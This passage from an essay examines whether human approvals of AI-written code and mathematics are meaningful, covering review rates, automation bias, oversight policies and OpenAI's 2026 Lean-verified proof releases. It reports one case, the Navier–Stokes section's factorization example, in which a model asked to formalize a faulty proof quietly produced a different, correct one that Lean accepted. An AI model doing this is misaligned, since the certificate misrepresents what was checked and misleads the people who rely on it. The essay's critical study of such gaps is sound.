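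The company reached the goal after ten months. By then it attributed about 90 percent of proposed changes to AI. The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Measure | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
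| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number that received no human review grew about ninefold. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, about 39 of every 100 changes at that time received written comments and 11 received no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025. About 65 of those 310 received comments and 99 received no human review.

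He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary. Approving a harmless change without comment takes a reviewer's time and improves nothing, and the AI reviewers may have caught most of what people used to catch. If so, the company was right to move the work to software.

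The company may instead have become worse at noticing faults. A stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and the company can revert a faulty change only after someone finds the fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and the company finds and reverts 10 of them, for a revert rate of 1 percent. Later, 80 of 2,000 changes are faulty and it finds and reverts 20. The revert rate is still 1 percent, although the fault rate has doubled from 2 to 4 percent.

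The study can't show which reading is right. He et al. acknowledge that their measures cover only a short period and miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company could find out by having experts inspect a random sample of the changes that nobody reviewed. Other companies may see different effects, because this one was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what developers could spend on the tools.

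More encouragingly, people who did review AI-written code seem to have taken it seriously. After the target was announced, AI-written changes received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to merge. They were also about as likely as other changes to get a human review.

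Studies of other projects also have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five coding agents attracted more comments on average than human-written ones, though changes from all five merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review. Joint changes from developers with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members, though a cautious project would want the reverse.

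*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI changes was 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a small number of prolific people may account for much of it. Among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 percent, or to 40 percent in repositories active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is low.

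### Overruling a confident answer

Coding agents also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command that could delete files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests. Those approvals may have been reasonable, since perhaps 93 percent of the requests were harmless. It would be more useful to know how often users refuse the requests they should refuse.

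Psychologists call it automation bias when people trust a machine over their own judgment despite clear evidence that the machine is wrong. A newer term, cognitive surrender, means accepting an AI's output without thinking critically about it. Experiments can measure this kind of over-reliance because the researchers know which answers are wrong.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested 1,372 people in three experiments. Participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

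In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them how they were doing. Performance improved, but a faulty assistant still lowered it. This suggests that having something at stake helps but doesn't solve the problem. The participants were solving short puzzles, though, and an engineer who knows a codebase well may be harder to mislead.

### Rules that require a human

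Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to approve them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. First, people generally can't do what the policies ask, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and overruling it only when it is wrong. Second, the policies legitimize algorithms that people can't oversee well. An agency can adopt a faulty tool and reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that human becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone both the agency and the vendor can blame.

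Green was writing about governments, but Cigna's refusals illustrate the point well. Requiring a doctor's review was meant to protect patients, but it put a doctor's name on decisions that software had effectively made. The signature may also have made those decisions look more carefully considered than they would have without it.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. A research laboratory could apply the same test to its own approvals. Before relying on engineers to catch errors in AI-written code, it would have to measure how many they catch at the volume they actually face.

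An imperfect check is better than none if the approver catches some errors and everyone else remains just as careful. But if engineers test their code less thoroughly because they expect a reviewer to read it, an approver who catches 5 percent of errors could leave the laboratory worse off than it would be with no approver.

### When approvers do catch faults

How an organization sets up the work affects whether people defer to machines. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. This is better evidence for the answerability view than the foreclosure cases, because the participants expected somebody to hold them to account. It also suggests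 that a laboratory should question approvers about their accuracy rather than how quickly they cleared the queue.

Having to give reasons can help even when the approver gets the decision wrong. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal and explained that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden could see the flaw, since he needed the test to find out whether he was deficient. He took the case to an independent doctor, who reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. The written reason gave him something specific to dispute, which a bare signature would not have done. But Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal.

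Planted errors measure how many faults an approver catches, and they may also help the approver catch more. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Similarly, an approver whose AI system is usually right is looking for rare faults, and planting some makes them less rare. But the approver may start to see faults in sound code, and somebody has to remove the planted ones before the code merges.

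The evidence for smaller loads is less direct, because none of these studies varied how much work the same reviewers had. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have a fairly fixed amount of careful attention. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may merge without human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. The company could then save its reviewers for changes such as the scoring script and record openly that nobody had reviewed the rest.

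## What OpenAI vouched for in its AI-written mathematics

Mathematicians can leave much more checking to software than code reviewers can, because a computer can verify every step of a proof. OpenAI relied on such checks in 2026 when it published several batches of AI-written mathematics. By October it was releasing far more than its staff could plausibly have read. It made different promises about each batch, so the releases are a good test of the four views of signing.

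### Ten results in August

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on long-standing problems, such as how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced the arguments. People turned them into manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI said that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the results came about, and added, "we take responsibility for their correctness".

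The manuscripts run to 249 pages, which OpenAI's staff could have read. At an hour a page, it would take one person about six weeks. The company did not say whether anyone had followed every step. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file in the repository gave the review status as "agent-reviewed". In May, OpenAI had been more cautious with a result about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It sent the proof to outside mathematicians before announcing the result, and nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper.

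OpenAI wrote that it respected the concerns of signatories to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which appeared in June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. The declaration says that responsibility for the correctness of published mathematics "remains exclusively with the human authors", even if they used automated tools. But OpenAI's ten results had no human authors in the usual sense, and the company took responsibility as "we" without naming anyone.

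OpenAI also promised less than the declaration asks, since the declaration makes authors responsible for citing relevant earlier work completely and accurately, and OpenAI mentioned only correctness. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University soon complained, in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, that the sphere-packing proof presents as its own an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. OpenAI also later corrected its claim that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work and that the publicity was at fault.

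The August results have held up well on correctness so far. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters and found no confirmed error in a main result. One apparent error was the reviewers' own. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failure into the probability of success.

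The assessments are uneven, and Sienicki and Sienicki wrote at least one of them. Three chapters had only one assessment each. A reviewer of Chapter 8, on the volume of certain convex shapes, asked for major revisions because parts of the analysis were too compressed to check.

Other mathematicians have also begun to build on the results, which is better evidence. A paper by Song proves a stronger version of OpenAI's theorem on the closest vector problem, which is related to cryptography. If the two papers use the same definitions and Song's proof is right, OpenAI's theorem is true even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw.

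### What a formal proof certifies

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean flags it. A Lean proof with no gaps or extra axioms is therefore extremely strong evidence that the theorem is true as stated in the code.

A person still has to read that statement and the definitions behind it. Suppose the code for a theorem about fluids accidentally defines a "solution" as requiring the fluid to be both moving and at rest. Nothing meets that definition, so Lean would accept a proof that every solution stays smooth and also a proof that every solution breaks down, but neither proof would establish anything about fluids.

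This reading can be much shorter than the proof. Authors can put the statement and definitions in a short "challenge" file with the proof left blank. A program called a comparator then checks that the full code proves exactly that statement. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that lists each condition in a Lean theorem beside the matching assumption in the paper and marks any condition the paper does not state. An author can check the list without reading the Lean proof.

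If a signer wants to vouch for the written proof as well, somebody must compare it with the code step by step. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the published theorem may differ from the achievement a company advertises. A press release can be wrong even if the code and the paper are right.

### The referees who ran out of energy

Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians faced one that nobody could fully check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof combined about 250 pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but that they could not fully certify it and had no energy left to continue.

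The journal published the paper anyway in 2005. The referees had effectively stated the scope of their check, so readers could decide how much the remaining 1 percent mattered to them. But the 99 percent was a judgment rather than a measurement, because a referee who has checked almost everything cannot rule out a fatal error in the rest.

Hales was unhappy with this outcome and started a project to check the proof formally. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, using two systems similar to Lean. They had reorganized the argument, so the computer checked a newer version than the one the referees had read. The check established that the conjecture was true, but it did not show that every line of the 1998 proof was right.

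In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said that its model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it. OpenAI's staff could therefore have a complete formal proof without knowing how it worked, whereas Hales's team, whose formalization took more than a decade, knew what was in their code because they had written it.

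### A paper and its code that do not match

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. OpenAI's model produced a proof that it can. When OpenAI announced the proof, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem disputed the credit, alleging that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

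Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a different question: whether the Lean code follows the argument in OpenAI's paper. They explain the problem with a school-level example. Suppose someone wants to prove that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for all x ≥ −1

and factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. The right factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in this range. When Bastounis and colleagues gave the faulty proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version, the model used the right factorization and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the faulty proof was correct.

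This can happen whenever an AI must revise its code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

In the Navier–Stokes proof, they document two mismatches. One concerns an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where the paper claims

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Here F is a function, N⁻¹ reverses a certain kind of differentiation, and the subscripts give the number of derivatives each measure of size includes. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives on the right instead of m + 4, so it proves less than the paper claims. The other mismatch is in a bound on pressure, which depends on the size of the velocity in the paper but also on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place in Lean. The Lean code proves its bound by a substantially different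 argument.

Neither mismatch shows that OpenAI's theorem is false. The functions in Lemma 8.6 have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative is probably harmless. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. But the certificate doesn't cover the paper that people will read and try to learn from.

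They also make a more ambitious claim, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the hardest possible cases, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is to compare one paper with one piece of code. They found GPT-6 Astra useful for that comparison. It pointed out each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, although they still had to check its findings carefully by hand.

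OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is plausible and consistent with the company's description of its repository as containing formalizations of the "results" in the paper, which need not mean the arguments. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one, and OpenAI, rather than three outsiders, should have told readers that.

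*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) records such differences in numbered notes on where its Lean version departs from the published proof. One note explains that the printed condition k ≥ md is too weak for a later step, which needs k ≥ 400md, so readers can see how the printed theorem had to be repaired. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts guiding the work.

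### Results that nobody yet understands

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI said it had many more results to release. It approached several mathematicians about joining an advisory board, and they instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid. AGMAI says on its website that companies remain responsible for what they do with its advice.

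AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026) starts from the traditional norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves, and take full responsibility for it. That norm combines the reading view with the answerability view. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, AGMAI wants that person to release it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks.

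AGMAI has separate recommendations for papers that nobody understands. It would prefer that companies not test advanced problems on private models, but it wants them to release any significant results as soon as possible. It says the company must then take responsibility for making sure people come to understand the results, including by paying for some of the work, which it should not direct. None of the four views includes this duty, and a company could correct every error in a paper and still leave mathematicians with a true theorem that no one can explain.

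### The 722 manuscripts

A week later, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The company said that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a formal proof might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof and that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

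If each group has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. An expert who spent a week on each of the 216 would need more than four years. OpenAI did not claim that anyone had done this. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a representative told Retraction Watch that about half the results were released without full verification.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It put a notice on each explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs and correcting statements to updating a citation. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many manuscripts it had rechecked by then.

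Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae reported in late November that outside experts had detected the error that led to the withdrawals. If OpenAI is right, its own checks could find the error but came a day too late. Infobae also reported, citing an article in The Conversation, that some of the corrected papers had flaws that invalidated their conclusions.

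OpenAI followed only some of AGMAI's recommendations:

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Did neither |
| Publish summarized reasoning, time taken and estimated cost | Published summaries for some results, and estimates of the computing used |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions and citations |
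| Formalize proofs where possible, and state clearly which have been formalized | Formalized about 42 percent of the main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how they were chosen | Gave figures on problems attempted, but did not answer a journalist's question about whether the model had posed some itself |

The number of failures matters for the same reason that the unreported analyses in a Kosmos run do. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks it should also publish the problems the model could not solve. Failed attempts don't make a correct proof wrong, but if a model produces a few hundred convincing arguments in 4,000 attempts, some may contain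 errors that nobody has noticed, and the unformalized ones deserve more suspicion.

### For and against releasing everything

Critics mainly complain that OpenAI moved the work of checking onto people who had not agreed to do it. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

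Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and just one had a Lean proof. He chose the manuscripts by subject, so the spot-check bound doesn't apply to the whole release, but his experience suggests how much experts may have to read to find what is useful to them.

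Alex Townsend of Cornell suggested that OpenAI first announce only the manuscripts with Lean proofs. This seems the strongest of the proposals, because other mathematicians would have had less to read at first, and those results were very likely true. OpenAI could have released the rest later with a clear warning.

The case for releasing everything at once is that an unchecked proof can still be valuable. Someone working on the same problem may see how to repair the proof, and someone about to spend a year on the problem would want to know that a possible solution exists. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than earlier releases had. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of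 the release began a new era for mathematics.

Publishing results also lets others correct them. Bastounis and colleagues could compare the Navier–Stokes paper with its code only because OpenAI had published both. But this is a better reason to keep an open archive of unverified results than to present them as discoveries. OpenAI described the October release as an effort "to push the frontier of human knowledge", which is hard to reconcile with calling it raw data.

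### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI handled its next large result differently. On October 26, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. The result would mean that the equations physicists use for several fundamental forces have a rigorous mathematical foundation. The written proof was 1,147 pages long. OpenAI waited until the Lean version was finished to announce the result, but published neither version. It gave both to a committee of five physicists, led by David Gross, who were to decide what to do with them. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

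On November 10, the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked that the formal version matched the problem. They kept the written proof private and said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Reading it at an hour a page would have taken one person about 29 weeks.

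The physicists' statement is a good example of an honest attestation because readers knew who had done the checking, what they had checked, and what they did not understand. The million lines of code are also less of a problem than the million lines of the Bun port, because Lean checked every step of the proof, while Sumner's tests could miss a bug. The physicists could therefore concentrate on whether the code stated the intended result.

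Critics objected on that point. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that OpenAI's theorem falls short of the prize problem because it proves only "weak existence". The problem's official description excludes such proofs unless they also establish certain properties of the theory. Roughly, a weak proof shows that a series of approximations must have some limit, but not that the limit behaves as physicists need it to.

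The committee disagreed, and its judgment carries weight because one member, Jaffe, had co-written the official description. His co-author, Edward Witten, called the proof a "very important milestone". It may be a milestone and still not meet the terms of the prize. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because both sides could agree that the code proves its theorem and still disagree about whether that theorem is the one OpenAI advertised.

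The secrecy made the dispute harder to resolve. An update to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, on the same blog, reports that in October AGMAI called for immediate release. The committee later compared its role to that of arXiv's moderators, who check submissions before posting them. A reader commenting on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the blog, objected that this would be like moderators publishing an extraordinary title and abstract while withholding the paper. The objection seems right, because a committee that wants to prevent an unchecked claim from spreading has to act before the press release.

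In late November, the committee relented and published the 1,147 pages, along with assessments of OpenAI's further claims about quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) and a unified theory of particles. According to the blog, these assessments are highly incomplete, and the unified theory lacks essential parts of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Announcing the results together gave the weaker claims some of the formal proof's credibility.

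### Which view fits which release

The August release fits the answerability view best. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of all ten results but did not say who had read them. Nobody has yet confirmed a serious error in a main result, so the promise hasn't been seriously tested. It also doesn't settle the dispute over credit, because a correct paper can still treat other mathematicians unfairly. And because OpenAI wrote "we" without naming anyone, a critic who wants an explanation has to hope that the company will choose a suitable person to give it.

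The process view comes closest to fitting the Navier–Stokes case. Readers can believe the theorem because Lean checked it, even if no one at OpenAI understood the whole argument. But the view fails for the paper, because Lean checked a proof in code, and it was unclear how that proof related to the published one. A signer who vouches for a process has to say what the process produced.

The 722 manuscripts fall roughly into two groups, those with a Lean proof and those without. For the first group, OpenAI could point to a stated check, subject to the same doubts about whether the proof matches the paper. For the second, its general warning about possible errors was close to a blanket disclaimer. No named person had traced every main claim, so most of these results would not meet the stated-checks view's minimum for a signature. OpenAI could still be answerable for them by repairing and explaining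 errors. It did well on repair, withdrawing or revising 17 manuscripts within a day, and partly well on explanation, through the notices. But it could respond to errors only after somebody had found them.

The Yang–Mills committee followed the stated-checks view more closely than OpenAI had in any of its own releases. The committee told readers what five named experts had checked, but readers could not examine the code for two weeks or read the written proof for about a month. An accurate account of what was checked is much less useful if readers cannot inspect the parts that its writers say nobody understood.

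The reading view fits only the proof from May, which nine outside researchers had studied closely enough to write a companion paper. Under that view, OpenAI could not have signed the Navier–Stokes theorem, one of the later releases, until somebody understood it, despite very good evidence that the theorem is true. A defender of the view could answer that the company should have released the code unsigned and left mathematicians to sign an explanation when they had one. AGMAI's recommendations come close to this, except that the company would also help pay for the explanation.
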